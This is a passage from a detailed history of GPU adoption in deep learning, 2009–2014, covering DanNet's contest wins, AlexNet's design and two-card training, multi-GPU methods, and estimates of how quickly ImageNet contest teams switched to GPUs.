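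Other speech groups followed quickly. *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues), by researchers from Toronto and Google, described a "resurgence" of neural networks in the field. By November 2012, four research groups had published a joint survey, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), which reported that deep networks beat the older mixture models on a variety of tests, sometimes by a large margin. A year later, Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, called the combination of deep networks and senones arguably the largest gain from a single technology in speech recognition. He had helped to develop it, but errors fell enough to make the claim plausible.

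### Digits, toys and traffic signs

The image results came mainly from IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, where Dan Cireşan wrote GPU code in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) began with fully connected networks trained by ordinary backpropagation, without layer-by-layer pretraining. They tested them on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. At the start of every pass through the training data, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped the digits, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice. The best network had 12 million weights and an error rate of 0.35%, compared with the previous record of 0.39%.

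The best network misread 35 digits, compared with 39 for the previous record, a difference small enough to be luck. Cireşan and colleagues trained five networks of different shapes, and the other four did worse than the old record. The simplicity of their method was more striking than the margin, because the earlier records had come from more complicated methods.

The best network took 114.5 hours to train on a GTX 280, the card that Stanford had used. Cireşan and colleagues reported that the GPU was 40 times faster than the CPU, so the same training would have taken more than six months on the CPU. They dismissed the CPU's vector instructions because these could make the program at most four times faster, "which is not enough". This suggests that their baseline did not use them. If so, a better CPU program might have reduced the GPU's speedup to about 10x and trained the network in about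 seven weeks, which is slow but feasible.

In January 2011 the group moved to convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes a GPU program that could train networks of almost any shape. Earlier GPU programs for convolutional networks had fixed many of the choices in advance to suit the hardware. The newer GTX 480 card had a cache between its cores and its main memory, so the programmers no longer had to manage every movement of data by hand. Switching from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480 was enough to make the program two to three times faster.

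Cireşan and colleagues' GPU program was 10 to 60 times faster than their CPU version, with the largest speedup on the largest networks. One pass through the training data took 35 minutes on the GPU and more than 35 hours on a four-core Core i7-920. They had the compiler optimise the CPU code, which probably ran on a single core. Using all four cores might have cut the largest speedup from 60x to around 15x, within the range that researchers of the time could expect.

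The group set records on several tests over the next year. The table shows the error rates.

| Test | Content | Best result by others | Group's result in 2010 or January 2011 | Group's result in February 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 handwritten digits | 0.39% | 0.35% | 0.23% |
| NORB | Photographs of toys | 2.87% | 2.53% | |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes | 20.40%, later 18.50% | 19.51% | 11.21% |
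| Scanned Chinese characters | 3,755 characters | 10.01% | | 6.5% |

The gains up to January 2011 were modest. The 2.53% error rate on NORB is the average of 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and single networks ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%. Training took about five passes through the data, so one network needed about three hours on the GPU and a week on the CPU. All 100 would have taken about 12 days on the GPU and two years on the CPU. A researcher with a GPU could therefore train enough networks to tell whether a difference between two designs was real or due to chance.

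Uetz and Behnke, who published the older NORB record in 2009, had also used CUDA. Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* lists their work, along with papers from 2006 and 2010, among the GPU-trained convolutional networks that came before Cireşan's.

The larger gains came from averaging the predictions of several networks. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reduced the MNIST error to 0.31% by combining several plain networks. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) averaged 35 convolutional networks and reached 0.23%, close to the human error of about 0.2%. Each network took almost 14 hours to train, so all 35 took about 20 days of GPU time. A CPU ten to twenty times slower would have needed between seven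 months and more than a year.

The Chinese characters required the most computation, with 938,679 training images. One training pass took 3.4 hours on a GPU, while the forward pass alone took 27 hours on a CPU described as "normal". Since the forward pass is about a third of the arithmetic, a full training pass on the CPU would have taken around 80 hours, about 24 times as long as on the GPU. At that rate, a few days of GPU training would have taken months on the CPU.

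### Contest wins

Schmidhuber later called the group's convolutional network DanNet, after Dan Cireşan. According to Schmidhuber (2021), it won four contests in a row: Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs in August 2011, dividing images into their parts in 2012, and finding signs of cancer in large medical images in September 2012. Hsu places all four wins in 2011. Schmidhuber's dates are more specific, but he headed the winning laboratory, and he gives two slightly different dates for two of the contests.

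The traffic sign contest is the best documented. Entrants had to sort cropped photographs of German road signs into 43 types. Milakov, an Nvidia engineer, gives the ranking in the talk *Deep Learning with GPUs*.

| Entrant | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Cireşan's group | Convolutional networks trained on GPUs | 0.56% |
| Human test subjects | | 1.16% |
| New York University | Convolutional networks | 1.69% |
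| CAOR | Random forests | 3.86% |

*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* gives an error rate of 1.19% for the human subjects, which does not change the ranking, and adds that the organisers revealed this figure only after the deadline. On a test set of about 12,500 images, the winners made around 70 mistakes and the New York group more than 200, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck.

The result is slightly weaker evidence for GPUs than for convolutional networks, which took the top two places among the machines, because Milakov mentions GPUs only for the winner. Their contributions are hard to separate, since the winning method relied on combining many networks. The version that Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber described in 2012 combined 25 networks and reduced the error to 0.54%. It took 37 hours on four GPUs, or about six days on one. If a GPU was 10 to 20 times as fast as a CPU, a single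 CPU would have needed two to four months.

### Why speech groups moved and vision groups mostly did not

By the end of 2011, GPU-trained networks had improved results in both speech and vision, and had also won vision contests. Speech groups adopted them within about two years, but most vision researchers kept to their existing methods. Hsu argues that the Swiss wins could not change the field because their datasets were much smaller and less comprehensive than ImageNet.

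Hsu's point holds up better if "small" means narrow in subject matter, because dataset size alone can't be the reason. The Chinese character set had nearly a million training images in 3,755 classes, while the ImageNet contest that AlexNet won in 2012 had 1.2 million in 1,000 classes. But each Chinese image was one centred character, 48 pixels across, and mainstream computer vision researchers wanted to recognise ordinary objects in ordinary photographs, not isolated characters. The closest test the Swiss group tried was CIFAR-10, where its lead in January 2011 was less than one percentage point. The large improvement, to an error rate of 11.21%, came in February 2012 and was still on thumbnails.

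Speech researchers, by contrast, saw the new method do better on their own problems, which were a phone-call test they already used and search queries from a working product. They also had less to change. The neural network replaced the mixture model, while the hidden Markov model, the senones and the software that searched for the most likely words all stayed. This arrangement was familiar because speech groups had tried similar combinations in the 1990s. In image recognition, the usual methods extracted hand-designed features and passed them to a classifier. A convolutional network learned its features from the raw pixels, so adopting it would have made much of a vision group's expertise and code unnecessary.

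Where and when the work appeared may also have played a part. The traffic sign contest took place at a neural network conference and the handwriting contest at a conference on document analysis. Schmidhuber says the work reached the computer vision community only in July 2012, with a paper at the field's leading conference, about three months before AlexNet's win.

Schmidhuber nonetheless credits DanNet with triggering the revolution in deep convolutional networks and describes AlexNet as a similar network that came later. His claim to priority is strong if it is limited to contests, because his group's GPU-trained convolutional network won the handwriting and traffic sign contests in 2011, more than a year before AlexNet's win. Others were first to train convolutional networks on GPUs, as Raschka's list shows. The claim that DanNet triggered the revolution needs evidence of influence, such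 as vision groups changing their methods in late 2011 or early 2012. Schmidhuber mentions interest from industry, including work with the steelmaker ArcelorMittal on finding defects. But Hsu finds almost no neural networks in the leading vision papers before AlexNet, which suggests that a revolution was not yet under way in that field.

### Possible start dates

The table lists the events that could mark the start of the move to GPUs. The last column gives the time from each event to October 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky presented AlexNet to vision researchers.

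| Start | Event | Level of proof | Time to October 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2009 | Stanford timings | Timing | About 3¼ years |
| Late 2009 | Records on TIMIT and NORB | Better result | Just under 3 years |
| March 2010 | MNIST record | Better result | 2½ years |
| September 2010 | Microsoft submits its voice search result | Better result | 2 years |
| August 2011 | Traffic sign win | Contest win | 14 months |
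| October 2012 | AlexNet | Contest win | None |

Mid-2009 is the natural starting point for measuring how long people took to act on a known speedup. Anyone who already trained networks could have used the Stanford group's methods.

One could date the shift to better results to late 2009, when researchers who cared only about accuracy also had a reason to look at GPUs. That case is a little weak, because the gain on TIMIT was 1.4 percentage points and both tests were small. MNIST was much better known, which favors March 2010, but that record is the least convincing because its margin was four test digits.

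For speech, September 2010 is the best date for the shift from faster training to better results. By then Microsoft had clearly beaten a strong conventional system on real queries, and a competing laboratory could see both the gain and that it took one graphics card and four days. By a stricter standard, the date might be 2011, when errors on telephone speech fell by a third.

In computer vision, the first proof that GPU training gave better results dates from either the traffic sign contest in August 2011 or AlexNet in October 2012. The handwriting win came three months before the traffic sign win, but it is less well documented. The traffic sign contest had a hidden test set, strong rivals and a wide winning margin, so a vision researcher looking for proof could have found it there. But if a contest counts only when the field cares about it, the proof came with AlexNet, and vision's move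 to GPUs should be timed from then, more than three years after the Stanford timings.

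## cuda-convnet and AlexNet, 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, a student in Toronto, described his first GPU program for convolutional networks in April 2009, the same year as the Stanford timings. About three and a half years later, AlexNet, trained with a much faster descendant of that program, won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

### The GPU routines

Krizhevsky (2009), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10, the set of thumbnail photographs that Cireşan's group also used. The network had one convolutional layer with 64 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, a step that averaged the layer's output over small squares, and ten outputs, one for each class. Convolution took about 90% of the training time, so most of the report is about two GPU routines for it, one for the forward pass and one for the gradient.

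In the forward routine, a block of 256 threads handles one image and one filter. The threads load the filter and a strip of the image into their shared memory, and each thread computes the weighted sum at one position. They then repeat this with a strip eight rows lower. Four strips cover the image, so each thread produces four of the 1,024 outputs.

The gradient routine is also a convolution. The gradient of one weight is a sum over all positions of the filter, and each term is the error at that position times the pixel the weight multiplied there. The program can compute all 64 sums for a filter at once by sliding the 32-by-32 grid of errors over the image. But each image has its own errors, so the program can't load one grid for the whole batch, and Krizhevsky had to arrange the memory differently.

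With 128 images and 64 filters, the forward routine took 13.18 milliseconds and the gradient routine 10.54. Krizhevsky reported speedups of 125x and 156x, respectively, over equivalent programs on a 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo. The forward routine needs about 3.2 billion operations, so the GPU performed 244 billion a second and the CPU about 2 billion. A dual-core chip of that speed has a theoretical peak of about 38 billion, so the CPU program reached only 5% of it. A CPU program running at the peak would have cut the forward speedup to about 6x. On his web page, Krizhevsky reported a speedup of 140x for the whole network on a GTX 280, but suspected that the figure would shrink if Intel added convolution to its library.

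The network took 20 minutes to train and classified 58% of the test images correctly, compared with 65% for the best other method he had tried. He knew of no other GPU program for this kind of convolution, although Yann LeCun had told him that students at UC Irvine claimed a 100x speedup. Microsoft researchers had published such a program three years earlier, so groups were probably repeating one another's work.

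By August 2010 Krizhevsky was training two-layer networks on 1.6 million tiny images (*Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10*, 2010). In June 2011 he put a new package, *cuda-convnet*, online. It ran only on Nvidia's GTX 400 and 500 cards and their Tesla equivalents, and its convolution was several times faster than his older routines. Users could define almost any arrangement of layers in a text file, without writing GPU code. The package trained a network to 26% error on CIFAR-10 in 80 seconds and to 11% in 75 minutes, about the same error that Cireşan's group reported in February 2012.

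The source code of *cuda-convnet* has three convolution routines. The first computes a layer's outputs, the second computes the gradients of its weights, and the third computes the errors at its inputs. The 2009 network needed only the first two because no layer below its single convolutional layer had weights to learn.

### The network

Ilya Sutskever, a fellow student, persuaded Krizhevsky in 2011 to try a convolutional network on ImageNet, with Geoffrey Hinton as supervisor. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the resulting network, which has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The counts of weights and multiply-and-add steps below are calculated from that description and leave out the constants that each layer adds.

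| Layer | Filters or outputs | Weights | Steps per image | Input from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3 | 34,848 | 105 million | Image |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,200 | 224 million | Same card |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 884,736 | 150 million | Both cards |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 663,552 | 112 million | Same card |
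| 5, convolutional | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,368 | 75 million | Same card |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 outputs | 37.7 million | 38 million | Both cards |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 outputs | 16.8 million | 17 million | Both cards |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 outputs | 4.1 million | 4 million | Both cards |

AlexNet has 61 million weights, which the paper gives as 60 million, and its forward pass takes about 724 million multiply-adds per image. The convolutional layers account for 92% of the multiply-adds but only 4% of the weights, and the fully connected layers account for the rest.

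Krizhevsky and colleagues also replaced the sigmoid or similar curve usually applied to each weighted sum with max(0, *x*), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with this function reached 25% training error in a sixth of the passes through the training data needed by one with the usual curve. That speedup is about as large as a GPU's advantage over a CPU running well-written code, and the new function would have helped on a CPU as well.

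### Why the network needed two cards

Krizhevsky had two GeForce GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" states that 1.2 million training images could support networks too large for one card, but it does not break down the memory use. By a rough count, the weights, their gradients and a running average of recent changes take 0.7 gigabytes. For a batch of 128 images, the outputs and errors of every layer take another 1.3 gigabytes, and the images themselves a little under 0.1. That makes about 2 gigabytes before any working space for the convolution routines, so AlexNet may have just fitted on one card, with little room for anything larger.

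The group put half the filters of each layer on each card. The filters in layers 2, 4 and 5 read only from filters on their own card, so the cards exchanged data only before layer 3 and in the fully connected layers, rather than at every layer. The cards could read and write each other's memory without going through the computer's main memory.

Judging by the layer sizes, about 61,000 numbers per image passed between the cards in the forward pass, assuming the cards sent them after pooling, which shrinks some layers' outputs. If every layer had taken input from both cards, the figure would have been about 260,000. Limiting the connections also cut the arithmetic by more than a third, because each filter in layers 2, 4 and 5 had half as many inputs.

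The group compared this design with a one-card network that had half as many filters in most convolutional layers. The two-card network's first-guess error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower, and it trained slightly faster. The second card therefore mainly allowed a bigger network rather than a shorter training run. The cards also specialised. In every run, the first-layer filters on one card mostly ignored colour, while those on the other mostly responded to it.

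The public copy of *cuda-convnet* can't train a network on more than one GPU, because its Python code passes only the first GPU on the user's list to the compiled program. Hsu explains that Krizhevsky extended the package to several GPUs for the ImageNet work. The 2012 paper pointed readers to the public package, and the extended version became public only in March 2025.

### Five to six days of training

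The images came in many sizes, so the group scaled each one and cropped it to 256 by 256 pixels. For every pass, the program took a random 224 by 224 piece of each image and sometimes mirrored it, which multiplied the number of possible training examples by 2,048. The CPU did this in Python while the GPUs trained on the previous batch, so it added no training time. The public source code also crops CIFAR-10 images at random and mirrors them with a 50% chance.

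The network then processed 128 images, and the program updated the weights with this rule:

*v* ← 0.9*v* − 0.0005*εw* − *εg*, then *w* ← *w* + *v*

Here *w* is a weight, *g* its average gradient over the batch, *v* the running change and *ε* the step size. The first term keeps part of the previous change, and the second pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The step size began at 0.01. The researchers divided it by ten by hand whenever the error on separate test images stopped falling, which happened three times.

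For each image, the program also switched off a random half of the outputs of the first two fully connected layers. This method, called dropout, stops the network from memorising its training images but roughly doubles the number of passes it needs. Training took five to six days for about 90 passes through 1.2 million images. That was about 840,000 updates, each taking a little over half a second.

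According to Hsu, Krizhevsky trained the networks on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house and spent about a year adjusting and retraining them. If each run had taken six days, that machine could have completed about 60 in a year.

### The contest

The contest, ILSVRC, had run every year since 2010. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and the main measure was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the right class was not among a program's five guesses. According to ImageNet's page for the 2012 contest, the organisers released the test images in July and opened the server for submissions in September. They withheld the test labels.

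Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered under the name SuperVision. The first and fourth rows below come from their paper, and the others also appear in ImageNet's table of results, to more decimal places.

| Entry | Extra training data | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | None | 18.2% |
| SuperVision, five networks averaged | None | 16.4% |
| SuperVision, seven networks averaged | Yes | 15.3% |
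| One network, first trained on all of ImageNet | Yes | 16.6% |
| ISI, the next team | None listed | 26.2% |

The extra data was the full ImageNet release of autumn 2011, with 15 million images in 22,000 classes. Two of the seven networks learned from it before training on the contest images. Without extra data, SuperVision still made 37% fewer errors than ISI, which combined classifiers built on several kinds of hand-designed features. A single network was eight percentage points ahead, so averaging several networks wasn't the main reason for the lead either.

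In ImageNet's analysis of the 2012 entries, SuperVision beat ISI in nearly all the categories, so its lead did not depend on a few easy ones. SuperVision also won the task of locating objects in the images, except on the 239 categories where the objects were hardest to locate. The group had seen a similar gap on the 2010 contest images, whose labels were public. Its network had a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best result published since then.

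### A win without a CPU timing

The AlexNet paper says that large convolutional networks had been "prohibitively expensive" to apply to high-resolution images and that GPUs had become fast enough, but it gives no CPU timing to prove a speedup. AlexNet therefore supplies two of the three levels of proof, a better result and a contest win. The evidence for the third, the speedup, comes from earlier work, including Krizhevsky's own timings against a slow CPU program.

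Training AlexNet took roughly 450 quadrillion operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. This assumes that each image required as much arithmetic as three forward passes through the network, and that training went through 1.2 million images 90 times. The Core i7-960 that Intel's engineers tested performed 94 billion operations a second in matrix multiplication. At that speed it would have needed about 55 days, and real training would have been slower. An ordinary CPU program 10 to 20 times slower than one GPU would have needed four to seven months.

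A determined group could have trained AlexNet once on a CPU, or trained the five averaged networks in parallel on five machines. The year of adjusting the network would have been far harder, because at 55 days a run, one machine could finish only six or seven runs in a year. Vision researchers in October 2012 therefore had a strong reason to think that such a network required GPUs in practice, even though nobody had shown them a comparison.

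GPUs alone don't explain AlexNet's success. In an epilogue to a 2017 reprint of the paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call the ImageNet data the essential missing ingredient. The muted response to the GPU-trained networks that won contests in 2011 fits that view.

### Florence, Google and the source code

The organisers held a workshop at a computer vision conference in Florence in October. ImageNet's workshop slides list SuperVision's talk last, from 17:05 to 17:30, followed by half an hour of discussion. Hsu reports that the veteran researchers there weren't convinced, although LeCun, who had worked on convolutional networks since the 1980s, called it a turning point for AI.

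Google soon bought DNNresearch, a company belonging to Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. Krizhevsky's web page gives March 2013, five months after Florence, as the start of his time at Google. The purchase shows that Google wanted these people and their method, but it is weak evidence of which hardware Google preferred. In the 2017 epilogue, the winners wrote that vision researchers switched to deep networks "over the next year or two". They were writing from memory, so a count of later contest entries that used GPUs would be better evidence.

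Other people were already using Krizhevsky's code before the contest. According to the change log for *cuda-convnet*, Hannes Schulz helped with a bug in July 2012, and a normalisation step that AlexNet also uses was added in March 2012. Later users included Daniel Nouri, whose version of *cuda-convnet* added dropout, and the Berkeley developers of Caffe, who wrote a tutorial reproducing Krizhevsky's CIFAR-10 results. A company that made a GPU add-on for Matlab used some of his other routines. This reuse was useful but limited. The package came with settings for small square images and ran only on certain Nvidia cards, and users had to compile it against the right version of CUDA.

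The original AlexNet code took much longer to appear. Hsu asked Krizhevsky about it in 2020, but Google owned the rights through its purchase of DNNresearch, and negotiations took five years. There were also many versions, and a team at Google helped to identify the right one. The Computer History Museum published the 2012 code on 20 March 2025 (*CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public*, 2025). Hsu notes that many programs called "AlexNet" on GitHub are reconstructions from the paper. For most of the years between the paper and the release, anyone who wanted to train the network across two cards as Krizhevsky had could study the design but not his program.

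### Training one network on several GPUs

AlexNet's split was specific to two cards, and other groups soon tried to train the same kind of network on more. There are two basic ways to divide the work. In model parallelism, which AlexNet used, each card holds part of the network, and the cards exchange the outputs of their parts. In data parallelism, every card holds a full copy of the network and trains on different images, and the cards exchange gradients to keep the copies identical.

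Yadan and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets*, trained an AlexNet-type network on up to four GTX Titan cards. Training took 6.6 days on two cards with model parallelism and 7 days with data parallelism. On four cards, it took 7.2 days with data parallelism alone and 4.8 days with a mixture of both methods.

Krizhevsky's 2014 note from Google, *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, uses a different method to parallelize each type of layer. In AlexNet, the convolutional layers do most of the arithmetic but have few weights, so copies on different GPUs can exchange gradients without transferring much data. The fully connected layers have most of the weights but small outputs, so dividing them across GPUs and exchanging the outputs requires less data transfer.

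The savings are large. With AlexNet's layer sizes, the gradients of the fully connected layers take up 234 megabytes, which would need 39 milliseconds to cross a link of 6 gigabytes a second, the speed Krizhevsky gives for his machine. The gradients of the convolutional layers take up 9 megabytes, and the inputs to the first fully connected layer take up less than 5 megabytes for 128 images.

In each training round on a machine with eight cards, every card runs its own 128 images through its copy of the convolutional layers. The first card then sends its results to the others, and all eight run those images through the fully connected layers, each computing a share. Meanwhile the second card sends its results, which removes much of the waiting. After all eight batches, each card receives the errors for its own images and works backwards through its convolutional layers. The cards then add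 up their convolutional gradients and update the weights.

This is the same as training with batches of 1,024 images, which hurt accuracy slightly. Krizhevsky reduced this loss of accuracy by updating the fully connected weights after every 128 images and the convolutional weights only after all 1,024. The method no longer computes the exact gradient of any single version of the network, but it worked better in his tests. He used a variant of AlexNet that was not split in two, and trained it on Nvidia K20 cards for 90 passes through the training data.

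| Cards | Batch, convolutional / fully connected | Hours | Speedup over one card | Errors on first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 / 128 | 98.05 | 1x | 42.33% |
| 2 | 256 / 128 | 50.90 | 1.93x | 42.27% |
| 4 | 512 / 128 | 26.78 | 3.66x | 42.44% |
| 8 | 1,024 / 128 | 15.91 | 6.16x | 42.86% |
| 8 | 1,024 / 1,024 | 15.68 | 6.25x | 43.28% |

Eight cards are less than eight times as fast as one, partly because they can't all exchange data at full speed at once. The fully connected layers are also too small to divide efficiently. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, Krizhevsky calculates that a card needs 2.09 microseconds per image for its share of the arithmetic and 2.73 microseconds to receive the data.

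Krizhevsky contrasts his speedup with 2.2x on four cards for Yadan's group and 3.2x on eight for another. But those groups started from much slower programs. Training took them 226.8 hours on one Titan and 256.8 hours on one K20X, though both cards are at least as fast as the K20. Because his code was faster, Krizhevsky's single K20 finished in 98 hours, ahead of Yadan's four Titans, which took 4.8 days, or 115 hours.

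Training AlexNet took five to six days on two GPUs in 2012. By 2014 it took about two days on two newer GPUs and less than 16 hours on eight. Krizhevsky's 2014 note has no CPU timing either. Its results, and the two others he compares them with, are all measured against a single GPU. By then the CPU was no longer the usual baseline, at least for the few groups training networks of this size.

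## How many researchers used GPUs, and by when

Krizhevsky's 2014 comparisons cover only a handful of groups, but two counts give some idea of how widely other researchers used GPUs. An Nvidia engineer worked out what share of the teams in the ImageNet contest used them, and two computer scientists at ETH Zurich recorded the hardware described in deep learning papers.

### Ninety per cent of whom?

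The 90% threshold for near-universal adoption could apply to every team in the contest, only the teams that trained neural networks, all published deep learning papers, or everyone who worked on computer vision. In 2011 a vision group that used hand-designed features and a linear classifier had little reason to buy a GPU. That group would count as a non-user among all contest teams or all computer vision researchers, but the other two populations would exclude it.

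The share of teams that used GPUs is a better measure here than the number of entries. In 2012 SuperVision, the AlexNet team, was one of seven teams but made four of the 29 entries. A chart by NVIDIA (2015), in a post inviting teams to that year's contest, plots the number of entries that used GPUs. That number would have risen even with a constant share of GPU users, because the contest was growing.

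It is also not obvious what counts as using a GPU. Three contest teams show the difficulty:

- Delta (2013) used GPUs to run a network that it had trained beforehand or obtained ready-made.
- GPU_UCLA (2013) wrote CUDA code to speed up an object detector that contained no neural network.
- BDC-I2R,UPMC (2014) computed image features on a cluster of GPUs and tuned other parts of its system on a cluster of CPUs.

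All three count as GPU users if any use of a GPU counts. If only training a neural network on a GPU counts, GPU_UCLA does not qualify and Delta may not either.

With only seven teams in 2012, all seven would have had to use GPUs to meet the 90% threshold for near-universal adoption, because six of seven is 86%.

### Teams in the ImageNet contest

Milakov, the Nvidia engineer whose slides ranked the traffic sign entries, gives the share of ImageNet teams using GPUs as 15%, 83% and 95%. These figures appear to be for 2012, 2013 and 2014, since his chart runs from 2010 to 2014 but has only three GPU figures. He does not explain how he counted, and Nvidia had an interest in a high number because it sold the cards, so the figures are worth checking against the organisers' lists of teams.

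For 2012, ImageNet lists seven teams across three tasks, six of them in the main task of classifying photographs. The 15% figure is almost certainly a loose rounding for one team, SuperVision, since one in seven is 14% and one in six is 17%, while two in seven would be 29%. Only SuperVision's description mentions GPUs. The others describe hand-designed features followed by simple, mostly linear classifiers. One of those teams could have computed its features on a GPU without saying so, but nothing suggests it.

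ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists 24 teams, so if 20 of them used GPUs, the share was 83%. The teams' descriptions make this believable. Seven of the first 13 teams in alphabetical order mention using GPUs or CUDA. Clarifai, which won the classification task, trained each network for ten days on one Nvidia card, and IBM's team also needed ten days on one card. Four more of the 13 describe convolutional networks without naming any hardware. If all four used GPUs, which is likely for networks of that size in 2013, the total is 11 of 13, or 85%.

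The 2014 figure is harder to check. At least 35 teams took part, and most did not describe their hardware. Among those that did, a team from Brno trained 17 networks on Nvidia's K20 cards, and Andrew Howard, who entered alone, designed his networks around the limits of GPU memory. ImageNet lists 22 teams on the classification task with only the supplied training images. Milakov's 95% may be 21 of those 22, though other totals would give the same percentage.

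If the figures are right, 20 of the 24 contest teams used GPUs in 2013, two short of the 22 needed for near-universal adoption, and the teams reached that level in 2014. That was about two years after AlexNet's win and five years after the Stanford timings.

However, GPUs were unusually easy to adopt in the contest. NVIDIA says it had supplied hardware for the previous two years to teams that needed GPUs, so a group that could not afford a card could still enter using one. A similar group outside the contest had to buy its own. NVIDIA does not say how many teams it helped.

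### A curve through three points

The spread of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few non-users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *p* is the share of users at time *t*, *t*₀ is the time when half have adopted, and *k* is the slope, which sets the speed of adoption. Converting each share to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of users divided by non-users, turns the formula into a straight line. For 15%, the log-odds are ln(15/85) = −1.73.

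| Contest | Share using GPUs | Log-odds | Share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15% | −1.73 | 20% |
| 2013 | 83% | 1.59 | 72% |
| 2014 | 95% | 2.94 | 96% |

The best-fitting line through the three log-odds has a slope of 2.34 a year. Going from 10% to 90% is a rise of 2 × ln 9 = 4.39 in log-odds, so the 10–90 time is 4.39 / 2.34, or about 1.9 years. The fitted curve reaches 10% of teams four months before the 2012 contest, 50% seven months after it, and 90% about six months after the 2013 contest.

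The logistic curve is fitted to only three points, so its estimates are imprecise. It has two adjustable parameters, which leaves only one degree of freedom to test its shape, and it fits poorly. The fitted value for 2013 is 11 percentage points too low. A logistic curve requires the log-odds to rise by the same amount each year, but they rose by 3.3 in the first year and 1.4 in the second. The estimated time for GPU use to rise from 10% to 90% is 1.3 years using only the first two contests and 3.2 years using only the last two.

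The middle of three evenly spaced points has no effect on the slope of the best-fit line. The 1.9-year result therefore depends only on the 2012 and 2014 figures, and the 2012 figure is a single team. The table shows how easily the result changes.

| Assumption | Slope per year | 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|
| Shares as Milakov gives them | 2.3 | 1.9 years |
| Two GPU teams of seven in 2012 instead of one | 1.9 | 2.3 years |
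| 90% in 2014 instead of 95% | 2.0 | 2.2 years |
| 99% in 2014 instead of 95% | 3.2 | 1.4 years |

The first contests, in 2010 and 2011, don't help fit the trend because Milakov gives no GPU share for either year. The winners in those years used support vector machines and a method based on hand-designed features. If the share was zero, its log-odds is minus infinity, so a straight line can't be fitted to it.

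Seven teams are also a poor guide to how many vision researchers used GPUs. Even if they had been a random sample, one GPU user among seven teams would give a 95% confidence interval for the true share from under 1% to 58%. They were not a random sample, because they had chosen to compete on the largest public set of labelled photographs, where GPUs helped most.

If no team used GPUs in 2011 and the share of teams using them only rose after that, the share passed 10% between the 2011 and 2012 contests and 90% between the 2013 and 2014 contests. The rise from 10% to 90% therefore took between one and three years, whatever the shape of the curve. The logistic estimate of 1.9 years is near the middle of that range, and the data don't justify a narrower range.

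### Papers on deep learning

Ben-Nun and Hoefler (2018) surveyed 240 works in *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning*, of which 147 presented experiments and gave details of the hardware. They report a clear trend towards GPUs, which dominate the papers from 2013 on.

This population is closer to the one that matters for hardware because the works are about deep learning or the methods behind it. They leave out most of the vision researchers who didn't train networks and so had no use for a GPU. The date also fits the contest, where GPU teams went from one in seven to a large majority in 2013. But GPUs could dominate with only a majority of the papers, so the finding does not show that 90% of them used GPUs in 2013 or in any later year.

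The choice of papers is a bigger problem. Ben-Nun and Hoefler were writing about parallel computing, or ways to split training across many cores or machines. They started with well-known papers, followed references from paper to paper, and added others from keyword searches, with the earliest dating from 1984. Their sample would probably miss someone who trained a modest network on a desktop computer and published in a medical imaging journal.

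The sample favors people who study parallel computing, and it is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the GPU share. These people are more likely than others to own GPUs and know how to program them, but they are also more likely to use large clusters of CPUs. Of the 240 works, 147 gave hardware details, and about half of those (73) used several machines connected by a network. The 2013 contest teams that described their machines mostly used a single GPU. Ben-Nun and Hoefler report that the number of machines per paper started very high because of one large project at Google, dipped slightly when powerful GPUs arrived, and rose again from 2015. The sample therefore probably gives too much weight to CPU clusters in the early years, and GPUs may have become common somewhat before 2013 among people with ordinary equipment.

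The survey's yearly paper counts must also be small. The preprint server arXiv received 577 computer vision papers in 2012, 852 in 2013 and 1,349 in 2014, according to figures in the survey. The survey's 147 papers span more than three decades, but even if they all came from those three years, they would amount to only about 5% of the arXiv total. Following references favours papers that later researchers cited. If GPU-trained networks got better results and therefore more citations, the survey would miss more of the CPU work.

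Publication also adds a delay. A paper from 2013 often describes training done in 2012, so the researchers may have switched to GPUs up to a year before the date in the survey.

### The 2014 winner trained on CPUs

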